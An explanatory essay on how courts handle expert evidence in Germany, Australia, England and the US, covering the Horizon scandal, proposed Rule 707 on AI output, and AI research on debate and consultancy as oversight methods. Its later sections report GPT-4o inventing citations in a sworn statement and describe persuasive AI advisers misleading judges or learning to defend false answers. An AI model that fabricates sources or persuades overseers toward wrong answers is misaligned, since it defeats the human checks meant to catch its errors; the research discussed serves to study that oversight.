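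Experts in Germany do face legal consequences. The court can withhold the fee of an expert who proves not to have been neutral. Section 839a of the Civil Code, the subject of *Civil Liability of Court-Appointed Experts in German Law*, also lets someone harmed by a judgment sue a court-appointed expert whose wrong opinion led to it, if the expert acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It therefore covers some careless mistakes as well as lies, whereas the penalties in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment applied only to lies. But Paul would have trouble using it against Emma, because she followed a method that other doctors accept and had no duty to mention the alternative. He would also need another expert to prove that her opinion was wrong.

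## Australia and England: experts questioned together and experts shared by both sides

Germany's court-appointed experts and America's rival experts can each give a misleading picture of what specialists think. Australian and English courts have tried two intermediate arrangements. In **concurrent evidence**, each side hires its own expert, but the experts testify together and can question each other. A **single joint expert** works for both sides, which jointly instruct the expert and share the fee.

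Australian judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, so they have felt less need than American judges to screen out doubtful experts. They can hear the testimony and then give it little weight. They were more concerned about bias, which they named in a survey around 2000 as the most pressing problem with experts.

### How experts testify together

Edmond's *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) traces concurrent evidence, which lawyers nicknamed hot-tubbing, to Australian experiments in the 1970s. Several Australian courts made it a formal part of their procedure in the early 2000s. It usually has five steps.

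1. Each side's expert writes a separate report, listing the facts and assumptions behind the opinion and its limitations.
2. Experts in the same field meet before the trial, usually without lawyers. In New South Wales, they must not follow any instruction to avoid agreement.
3. They write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on, and why.
4. At the trial they take the oath together and sit side by side, often in the empty jury box. The judge usually leads a discussion of the disagreements. Each expert explains a view, comments on the others' views, and may ask them questions.
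5. The lawyers cross-examine. Since all the experts are still present, anyone asking questions can get an immediate response from one expert to another's answer.

Garry Downes, a judge who headed a federal tribunal that reviews government decisions, describes a large example of experts questioned together in a paper published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006). Zoos in Melbourne and Sydney wanted to import eight Asian elephants. Sixteen experts testified in four days, up to four at a time. Some had spent their careers in zoos and others had studied animals in the wild. Two of them, an animal charity's head of wildlife and the director of a zoo association, were in Britain and could meet only by telephone, but they still produced several pages of agreements and disagreements. Both wanted better conditions for captive elephants, but they disagreed about the benefits of importing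 and breeding them.

The procedure is still in use. The tribunal's successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), covers it in a practice direction on expert evidence, which also has a section on generative AI in experts' reports.

### Time and cost

Australian judges report large time savings. Downes writes that a dispute over the boundary of the Coonawarra wine region took five weeks instead of an estimated six months. Peter McClellan, a senior judge in New South Wales, said that experts could finish in half or even a fifth of the usual time. But nobody held these hearings both ways, so the reported savings depend on guesses about how long the ordinary procedure would have taken.

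The experts' meeting may also account for much of the time saved. In one Australian land dispute, a tribunal asked two experts to confer during the hearing, and they agreed on every question about what the land could support. Once experts agree to that extent, questioning them together can't save much more time.

England offers a cleaner comparison of joint and separate testimony because opposing experts there normally meet and write a joint statement even when they testify separately. Judges there have estimated that testifying together took three days instead of five in one case, one day instead of two in another, and four hours instead of two days in a third.

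These estimates appear in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016). The council, an official body that advises on the civil courts, reviewed the procedure three years after England formally adopted it. It asked judges, lawyers and experts whether concurrent evidence had achieved four aims better than other methods. The table shows how many said yes.

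| Aim | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time at the hearing | 6 of 6 | 18 of 32 | 37 of 51 |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 9 of 32 | 23 of 51 |
| Improving the quality of expert evidence | 5 of 6 | 27 of 32 | 30 of 51 |
| Helping the court decide disputed points | 6 of 6 | 30 of 32 | 36 of 51 |

The review calls the judges' answers overwhelmingly supportive, but they came from only six judges, all of whom had chosen to use the procedure. Seven other judges who replied had never ordered it. Most of the lawyers knew it from arbitration, a private alternative to court, and only four had seen it in a court in England or Wales. The two sides in an arbitration can choose an arbitrator who already understands the technical subject, so these lawyers' views may be weak evidence of how a judge without that knowledge copes.

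The respondents were also rating different versions of the procedure. Only 15 of 49 experts said the judge had invited them to question the other expert directly. In 14 of 50 cases, lawyers also conducted a full cross-examination, which helps explain why some respondents thought the procedure saved no time.

Shorter hearings did not reliably save money. Experts have to meet and draft the statement, and a judge who will lead the questioning has to study the reports closely beforehand. One English judge compared this to preparing notes for a cross-examination. An Australian expert told Edmond that costs had gone down for the court but up by 150% for the expert's clients. None of the lawyers in the English survey said that the prospect of a joint session had led to an earlier settlement.

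### Whether experts become less partisan

Peter Heerey, an Australian federal judge, argued that experts become less partisan when they sit beside a respected colleague instead of with their own side. But experts in the English survey were divided, with 22 of 50 thinking that experts gave evidence more neutrally in a joint session and 21 thinking they did not.

Edmond interviewed more than 50 Australian experts, lawyers, judges and court workers, and watched hearings over several months. He found little evidence that questioning experts together reduces partisanship. He thought judges idealised scientists as cooperative and disinterested, and expected experts to behave that way once the lawyers stepped back. But lawyers still choose the experts, and if they know they will lose control of the discussion, they have a stronger reason to choose someone who won't make damaging concessions.

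Experts can also use the private meeting to their own advantage. One expert told Edmond they always offer to write the joint statement, because the other expert then only adds comments and "you take control of the whole process". Experts may also agree out of self-interest, since agreement can end the case sooner and spare them a cross-examination. Three neurosurgeons discussing a fourth may share an interest in keeping standards of liability low.

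Some experts don't cooperate. One Australian judge wrote that a joint session had "degenerated into an interdisciplinary brawl". In another case, the experts could not agree on what they had said at their meetings.

### Confidence, status and the judges' reply

Edmond asks how a judge should handle experts with different levels of experience and confidence. A barrister he interviewed feared that force of personality would prevail over logic. Several people in the English survey had similar concerns. One lawyer had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague, and one expert described a session as almost a case of "who dominates wins".

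Judges who favour the procedure have argued the opposite. McClellan said shy experts relax in a joint session and contribute fully. He also thought judges find it easier to choose between experts who speak for themselves, because a skilled lawyer can no longer distort what they say. Alex Gunning, an English barrister, told the Civil Justice Council that an expert who would be outmatched in a joint session would also do badly under cross-examination.

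Gunning's point is fair, since confidence helps witnesses in any kind of hearing, but it shows only that the joint session may be no worse than the alternative.

A medical negligence case that McClellan decided shows how much a judge may rely on a witness's manner. He praised the joint sessions and was impressed by a doctor who made "reasonable and appropriate concessions". Edmond points out that willingness to concede does not show whether an opinion rests on reliable evidence. Conceding may be a sign of honesty, but an honest doctor can be mistaken, and an experienced witness can learn to concede points that don't matter.

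Experts can also feel pressure in their meeting, which no judge sees. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a man injured by a drunk driver sued his own expert, a psychologist. She had signed a joint statement, drafted by the other side's expert, saying that he did not have post-traumatic stress disorder. She later said that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed and that she had felt some pressure to sign it. The UK Supreme Court held that clients could sue their experts for negligence. The ruling gives experts a reason to read drafts carefully, but it might also make some more reluctant to concede a point against their client.

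Judges can reduce some of the unfairness. In the English survey, 30 of 49 experts said the judge had not alternated who answered first. One expert, who always spoke first, had to interrupt and ask before he could reply to the two opposing experts. The Civil Justice Council recommended that judges consider alternating the order and asking each expert equivalent questions. It also advised judges to use ordinary cross-examination when one side seriously challenges an expert's competence or independence. According to HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017), the committee responsible for the rules then approved amendments based on some of the council's recommendations.

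### Satisfaction and accuracy

Most of this evidence concerns whether people liked the procedure. Downes said his tribunal was the only one to have scientifically evaluated any form of giving evidence. Edmond cites that evaluation but found little empirical evidence on whether concurrent evidence leads to correct decisions. A judge may feel better informed after a clear discussion and still believe the wrong expert. The English survey can't detect this, because it collected opinions about cases in which nobody independently knew the right answer.

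Edmond accepts that the procedure could help judges understand experts, because the experts can explain themselves at greater length, respond to each other immediately, and answer the judge's questions. This is a real benefit, but the judge has to know enough to ask useful questions. One judge in the survey thought that concurrent evidence should be the default for valuation disputes but would be "very dangerous" for cutting-edge science or medicine, which would mean that it works best where a lay judge needs the least help.

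Another worry is that experts who discuss a question together may compromise, as one lawyer in the survey thought they did. Suppose one valuer says that a shop is worth £800,000, another says £1.2 million, and one of them is right. A judge who settles on £1 million will always be wrong by £200,000. A judge who chooses one of the valuers will be wrong by either £400,000 or nothing, which is better on average only if the judge chooses correctly more than half the time. So compromise is sensible when the judge can't tell which valuer is right. But a question such as whether a drug caused a disease has no midpoint, and two experts who agree on a vague answer may only be hiding their disagreement.

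### The duty to the court

England relied more on changing whom experts work for. Lord Woolf, a senior judge, led a review of civil justice in the 1990s and complained about the growth of a "litigation support industry". The Civil Procedure Rules, based on his recommendations, took effect in 1999. Part 35 gives experts a duty to help the court, which overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Australian courts later adopted codes of conduct with a similar duty.

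The duty gives an expert a good reason to refuse when a lawyer asks for a more helpful report, but it does less about bias the expert is unaware of. Most of the forensic psychologists in Murrie and colleagues' experiment thought they were relatively free of bias, so they could have signed a declaration of independence in good faith. Edmond adds that judges have no reliable way to tell an expert who is breaking the duty from one who genuinely holds an unusual view.

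A more specific English requirement may be more useful. When specialists hold a range of opinions on a question, the expert's report must summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own view. Under this rule, Emma, the expert in Timmerbeil's imaginary German case, would have had to mention the method that most of her colleagues preferred.

### One expert for both sides

Part 35 also lets an English judge order the two sides to use a single joint expert. If they can't agree on one, the judge can choose from a list they have prepared or set another way to choose. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other, and both are normally liable for the fee. After the report arrives, they can send the expert written questions to clarify it. Both sides have usually had a chance to choose a joint expert, unlike an expert appointed by the court alone.

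When deciding whether to order a joint expert, the judge considers the amount at stake, whether sharing an expert would be quicker and cheaper, and whether the subject is well established or the court needs to hear a range of opinion. A joint expert therefore suits a modest claim about the cost of repairing a roof better than a large claim about a disputed cause of cancer. In lower-value cases, the court normally allows only one expert on each issue. Since 2013, anyone seeking permission to use an expert has had to estimate the cost and identify the issues, which encourages judges to consider early whether one expert would be enough.

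A side that dislikes the joint report can sometimes get another opinion. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), Woolf held that a court should generally allow this if the side's reasons are not fanciful, though it may refuse when little money is at stake. The dissatisfied side should usually try written questions first. If it then hires its own expert, the two experts should meet, and both should testify only as a last resort. An English litigant who can afford a second opinion therefore has a clearer route to one than Timmerbeil's German patient had.

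The government department then responsible for the English courts thought in 2002 that joint experts had probably contributed to earlier settlements and might have cut costs. Both effects are plausible, because one expert usually charges less than two, and the two sides have less to argue about when they expect the judge to hear only one opinion. Some of the saving disappears when each side privately hires an adviser to look for mistakes in the joint report, since the parties are then paying three experts. Earlier settlement is also not evidence that the joint reports were accurate, because people can settle on the basis of a mistaken report.

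Downes was not surprised by reports that single experts were working well. Using one expert shortens the hearing and makes the judge's task easier, but leaves no other opinion to test the evidence against. He discussed a case described by a retired judge, Hal Sperling, in which two experts looked at the same X-ray. One thought it obvious that a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs, and the other saw only normal variation. Sperling asked what a judge was supposed to do with such a disagreement. Downes replied that the court should not have a single expert decide, because the result would depend on which of the two it happened to choose.

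He thought a single expert might be suitable for measuring the background noise at a building site, although even there the instrument could be faulty. Predicting the noise after the building opens takes more judgement, and he wanted several opinions on that. His argument is strongest when competent specialists might disagree. When nearly all of them would agree, a second expert adds expense and might give the judge a false impression of doubt.

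### What a joint statement gives a judge

David Grant, an English judge who specialised in construction disputes, called the experts' joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". It can reduce two long reports to a short list of questions. Suppose the two valuers agree that the shop earns £60,000 a year in rent, and that its value is the rent divided by the yield, which is the annual return a buyer would expect. One valuer uses a yield of 5%, which gives £1.2 million, and the other uses 7.5%, which gives £800,000. Their reports may differ on many pages, but the yield explains the whole £400,000 gap, so the judge can ask what returns buyers of similar shops have accepted.

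The Civil Justice Council warned that experts sometimes appear to agree in a joint statement when they do not, and one lawyer described a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on such points. Even when two experts do agree, they can both be wrong. A judge can reasonably spend less time on points of agreement, but should still let a lawyer raise a specific objection.

The reasons for disagreement are as important as the list, because a lay judge can resolve some kinds of dispute better than others. Downes notes that experts may differ because they belong to rival schools of thought, have assumed different facts, or read the same evidence differently. If two doctors disagree only because one assumed that a worker already had back pain before an accident, the judge can check the medical records. If they belong to rival schools of psychiatry, the judge may have no good way to tell which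 school is right, but at least knows that the case depends on that question. The list is especially useful when the subject is too large for a judge to master, as with the computer system in the Post Office Horizon trial, where the experts wrote several joint statements.

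## Evidence from machines: the Post Office Horizon trial and proposed Rule 707

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained, in its British branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and if a branch held less cash than Horizon said it should, the Post Office usually demanded that they make up the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted many of them itself. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data.

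Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear after the sub-postmaster pressed enter, so they kept pressing it. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left the accounts £24,000 short. Fujitsu then looked for similar cases and found 112 over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, but the corrections depended on somebody noticing the error.

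### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its output. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, advised dropping this requirement. The Commission thought prosecutors would struggle to meet the requirement for complex systems, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from data entry mistakes. Parliament agreed, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, in which case the prosecution had to prove that it was.

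This is sensible for a till receipt that nobody has reason to doubt. But sub-postmasters who suspected Horizon needed evidence of its faults, and most of it was in Fujitsu's support records. They could see that the total was wrong but had no way to find out why.

When sub-postmasters did challenge the system, Fujitsu's own staff vouched for it. In 2007 a judge ordered Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000 and pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000. A Fujitsu support specialist had testified that she had found no sign of a computer problem in his branch.

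Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had lawyers and an expert when she stood trial for theft in 2010. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he lacked the records to test them, and judges refused her lawyers' requests for more. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. He had recently written a note about a bug in a newer version of Horizon that had caused errors in dozens of branches' accounts, but nobody gave it to Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

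In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had breached an expert's duty to the court by not mentioning bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. The jury had heard about Horizon's reliability from Jenkins, an employee of the company that made it. He knew far more about the system than McLachlan did, and the jurors had no way to tell what he had left out.

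### Two experts and the error log

In 2019 about 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, got a trial about Horizon itself. The parties agreed on 15 questions, including how likely the system was to cause shortfalls and whether Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The judge, Peter Fraser, sat without a jury. He headed a specialist court for technology and construction disputes, so he was better prepared than most judges to follow the evidence.

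Each side had its own computer expert, Jason Coyne for the sub-postmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office. Unlike McLachlan, they had Fujitsu's records. These included the Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and workarounds, and more than 200,000 tickets recording how staff had investigated individual problems. The Post Office had resisted handing over the log. After the hearings ended, it disclosed thousands of earlier versions of entries that Fujitsu had said no longer existed.

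In one of their four joint statements, the experts agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts. This settled a question that individual sub-postmasters had been unable to resolve for nearly 20 years, and Fraser could understand it without reading any computer code.

Both experts also agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust", by which they did not mean free of faults. This agreement was less useful, because Fraser still had to decide how robust each version was. He found that the version in use until about 2010 was not remotely robust, that its replacement was somewhat better but still carried a significant risk of errors, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

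Coyne had searched the log and the tickets for particular faults and traced each one's effect on branch accounts, while Worden gave more weight to the system's design and its safeguards against error. Worden also used statistics to estimate how often bugs affected a branch's monthly accounts, and concluded that bugs were very unlikely to explain a given sub-postmaster's losses.

Fraser preferred Coyne's analysis. He rejected Worden's statistics partly because they assumed that bugs affected branches roughly evenly, when many appeared only under particular conditions. He also criticised Worden for relying on the Post Office's version of disputed facts without working out what would follow if the sub-postmasters were right. A careful outsider, such as a judge, can find these faults without being able to repeat the calculation, by asking what it assumes and whether the expert has considered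 both sides' facts.

An average can also mislead when the cases that reach court are unusual. Suppose branches produce 3 million monthly accounts and bugs cause a false shortfall in 3,000 of them. The chance that a bug has affected a randomly chosen account is 0.1%. But the Post Office pursued sub-postmasters because their accounts showed shortfalls. If 6,000 accounts have a large unexplained shortfall, and bugs caused 3,000 of those shortfalls, the chance that a bug caused any given one is 50%.

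Coyne's method had a weakness too, since searching a log of errors is bound to turn some up, and the log alone doesn't show how common they were. But a few well-documented bugs were enough to refute the Post Office's longstanding claim that Horizon could not be responsible for the losses.

Ordinary witnesses also helped. Richard Roll, who had worked on Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. A Fujitsu manager first disputed parts of Roll's account, then had to correct his own statement.

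In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. The presumption that computers work properly was still law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. The ministry suggested leaving routine material such as text messages and digital photographs out of any new rule, because prosecutors use it constantly and would otherwise have to prove that every phone worked.

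### A reliability test for machines

American rule-makers have also struggled to decide which machines need a test. If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A facial recognition result is presented by a witness who merely pressed the button and has no idea how the system works.

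The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would make such output meet the same requirements as an expert's opinion. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department against. The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 after reading the comments.

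| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it | The same, but only if AI produced it |
| Reliability requirements | Those of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in full |
| Expert needed to show reliability | No | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
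| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the committee's note | Required by the rule |

The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition, which the committee borrowed from a 2020 law, makes the rule narrower, but it would probably leave out a system like Horizon, which mostly added up transactions. Horizon did so much damage partly because its output looked like simple bookkeeping. The 2025 text might not have covered Horizon either, because a court could treat a branch's accounts as ordinary business records rather than the equivalent of an expert's opinion.

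### What people objected to

Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the 2025 draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, warned that it would cover phone location data, surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Critics also found the exception for simple scientific instruments too vague. The committee accepted both points, limiting the redraft to AI and dropping the exception.

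The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) raised a harder objection. It supported the goal of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argued that the draft would let more of it in. Under the 2025 text, a party could have used the rule to present AI output without an expert at any stage. A lawyer trying to prove a doubtful conclusion might then have preferred a program to an expert witness, whom the other side could question.

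The redraft reduces this risk, because someone will ordinarily have to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee considered requiring an expert at the trial as well, but decided against it because good validation tests, in which researchers check a system against known answers, might one day be enough without an expert. An expert could therefore satisfy the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has helped develop the rule, thought that a written statement from an expert might be enough.

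In that case, the committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The warning is true, but it may not help jurors tell reliable output from unreliable output. New Jersey's instruction on eyewitnesses made mock jurors doubt strong and weak identifications alike.

Other critics thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department said it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) includes the argument that lawyers are unlikely to offer AI output without an expert because that would be risky for their own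 case.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. She said that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool does an expert's job when it searches the data for patterns or identifies someone's main contacts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the college endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony.

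Both sides of the argument over proposed Rule 707 have a stake in it, because the Justice Department's prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements and defenders represent the people machine-generated evidence is used against. Nobody has a good count of how often such evidence is used. Any count could be too low, because a defence lawyer who doesn't realise that AI produced a conclusion will not object to it.

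### How a judge would test an AI system

The committee's note to the redraft lists what a judge should look at. The list is more specific than the Daubert factors and includes several questions that a judge without technical training could ask.

- Whether the data used to train the system represents the kind of people involved in the case.
- Whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case.
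- What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the result.
- Whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it.
- Whether the opposing side has been told enough about how and why the system works.

The requirement for similar circumstances guards against the kind of mistake Fraser found in Worden's statistics. Suppose a facial recognition system makes the wrong match in 1% of tests overall, but in 10% of tests with dim, grainy photographs. If the police used one of these photographs, the 1% figure will falsely reassure a judge who doesn't ask what kind of photographs the testers used.

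When nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the committee thinks a judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe how developers trained the system and show that it has a low error rate. This fits Goldman's view that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, provided the test cases resemble the one in dispute.

### The rule stalls

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It first wanted to hear from technical specialists and lawyers, at a small conference during its autumn meeting, about how to define AI, how a party could prove a system reliable, and whether the courts needed a rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would now take more than three years to come into effect.

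The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or documents that a party passes off as real. These are a separate problem because the judge has to decide whether the item is authentic, not whether a machine's conclusion is sound. The committee has a working draft of another rule for them. Under it, someone who alleges a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not genuine.

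Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. But of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey early in 2026, only 15 had seen anyone challenge an item of evidence as a deepfake.

Neither rule seems close to taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports opposition from both lawyers and judges. For now, when a party offers AI output without an expert, American judges must apply rules that weren't written for it.

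### Treating an AI system's output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants to apply the older hearsay rule to AI by extending the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his article, in which he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out, because witnesses usually cannot repeat what another person told them to prove that it is true.

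The committee thought that the hearsay rule probably did not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Bellin treats the same fact as a reason for caution. Courts distrust hearsay because the jury never sees anyone question the person who made the statement, and the jury doesn't see anyone question a chatbot either when an officer reads out its answer.

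Bellin's approach has a practical advantage over Rule 707, because judges apply the hearsay rule every day and can exclude the officer's testimony about ChatGPT without deciding whether ChatGPT is reliable. But hearsay has many exceptions, and Bellin does not want to exclude all AI statements. One existing exception admits records that a business makes routinely, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A similar exception for AI could admit the output of any system that a company uses every day. The other side would then have to find the faults, as the sub-postmasters did.

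### Whether anyone can cross-examine a machine

The committee is right that a machine can't take an oath or go to prison for lying. A facial recognition program also can't answer a lawyer's questions. A chatbot can, but its account of how it reached a conclusion may be wrong. Human experts have a milder version of this problem, since they often fail to recognise their own biases.

But cross-examination is only one way to find out whether a witness is wrong, and some others work better on machines. An opponent with access to a facial recognition program could run it on thousands of photographs of known people, including people who look like the defendant, and count the mistakes. With a chatbot, the opponent could change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes, or ask fresh copies of the model the same question.

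The committee's own note suggests that an opponent might attack AI output with data, reports, an expert, or examples of the system contradicting itself. So the premise is too strong if it means that nobody can test an AI system's evidence. But it is a fair warning about what jurors will see if the opponent has no access to the system, or if the developer has replaced the version that produced the evidence.

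In 2019 the sub-postmasters' lawyers questioned the people who ran Horizon rather than the system itself, and the sub-postmasters' expert read the records those people had kept. Misra's lawyers had also been able to question a Fujitsu engineer, but they did not know what to ask because they lacked the records.

### Experts who use AI themselves

Rule 707 would not apply when a human expert uses AI and then testifies, because Rule 702 already covers that testimony. Lawyers can cross-examine the expert, but the expert may know little about how the system produced its answer. In a 2024 New York dispute over a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of the losses, but could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had relied on.

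The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tested Copilot himself by asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The three answers ranged from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, too little to matter much in most disputes over damages, but a judge with no technical training had found in a few minutes that the tool answered an arithmetic question inconsistently. Three identical answers would have been less informative, since a system can repeat the same mistake. Schopf ruled that lawyers in his court must disclose evidence generated by AI before offering it, so that he could decide whether to admit it.

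Expertise in AI does not prevent such mistakes. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave a sworn statement in a federal lawsuit over Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. He had used GPT-4o to help draft the statement, which cited two articles that did not exist. In January 2025 the judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded it. The opposing side could check the citations by looking up the articles. An error would have been much harder to notice if GPT-4o had cited real articles but been wrong about what they proved.

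Courts elsewhere have tried to deal with this before the expert writes the report. In New South Wales, experts need the court's permission to use generative AI to draft a report's contents. English experts are instructed to disclose their use of AI, which is easier to follow and doesn't rule out uses that might improve a report. But a general statement that an expert used AI doesn't show whether the AI corrected the grammar or supplied the conclusion. To find that out, the other side needs to see the expert's prompts and the system's answers, much as Coyne needed Fujitsu's error log.

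## Experiments with AI debaters and single AI advisers

Judge Schopf asked Copilot the same question three times to check whether to trust a single AI tool. AI researchers have run much larger experiments on whether people can tell when an AI system is right, and whether hearing a second system argue the other side helps. They use questions with known answers so they can count how often people reach the right one.

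### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. A typical debate has four steps.

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model.
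2. Both systems write an argument for their answer, often at the same time so that neither can respond to the other yet.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, usually for three rounds in all.
4. A judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In these experiments, the judge may be a person or a weaker AI system.

In consultancy, the judge hears only one AI system, the consultant. Researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the consultant before deciding.

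In ordinary consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. This resembles a trial in which only one side has an expert. Open consultancy, in which the AI chooses an answer and then argues for it, is closer to using a court-appointed expert, because the court does not tell that expert what to conclude. If debate beats ordinary consultancy, then two opposing advocates are better than one advocate assigned a side at random, but they may still be worse than a neutral explainer.

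Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, introduced the idea in *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) and argued that researchers should test debate against it. A debate researcher replied with a good reason for the coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it. A consultant that is wrong half the time removes this shortcut, so the judge's score shows how much the arguments themselves help. But an overseer choosing between a debate and a single adviser wants to know which leads to more correct decisions, and ordinary consultancy can't show that.

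Roger also thought a single adviser might sometimes do better than a debate. In his proposal, developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and accept its choice. Suppose an argument for the right answer convinces the judge 60% of the time, an argument for the wrong answer does so 50% of the time, and nobody can predict which individual arguments will work. An adviser trained only to convince would always choose the right answer, while a judge who compared one argument for each side would be right only a little more often than chance.

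An open consultant, a single AI adviser that chooses which answer to defend, works only if the truth is easier to defend to a judge who hears one side. If the false answer is easier to defend, the consultant will learn to choose it every time. A debate researcher objected that one could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept either argument alone, but would know that one was wrong after seeing both.

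### When debaters can quote what the judge has not read

Most early experiments used questions about long stories. Short debates between people did not help judges much. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. When skilled people debated, judges did better than with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), many of the mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

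In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems helped AI judges answer questions about a story the judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate between systems built to be persuasive, compared with 54% without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine. More persuasive single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, including when the advisers were wrong.

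Debate has a clear advantage here. If a consultant says that a character never left home and leaves out the sentence in which she boards a train, an opponent in a debate could quote that sentence. The judge then only has to read it, and in many of these experiments a program confirmed that quotes came from the story. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, each side can produce genuine evidence that the other omits.

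### When the judge has the same information

An overseer of AI research may have the whole proof or program and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied gaps in ability as well as information, using nine sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, coding, logic and science. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four AI models of varying ability judged.

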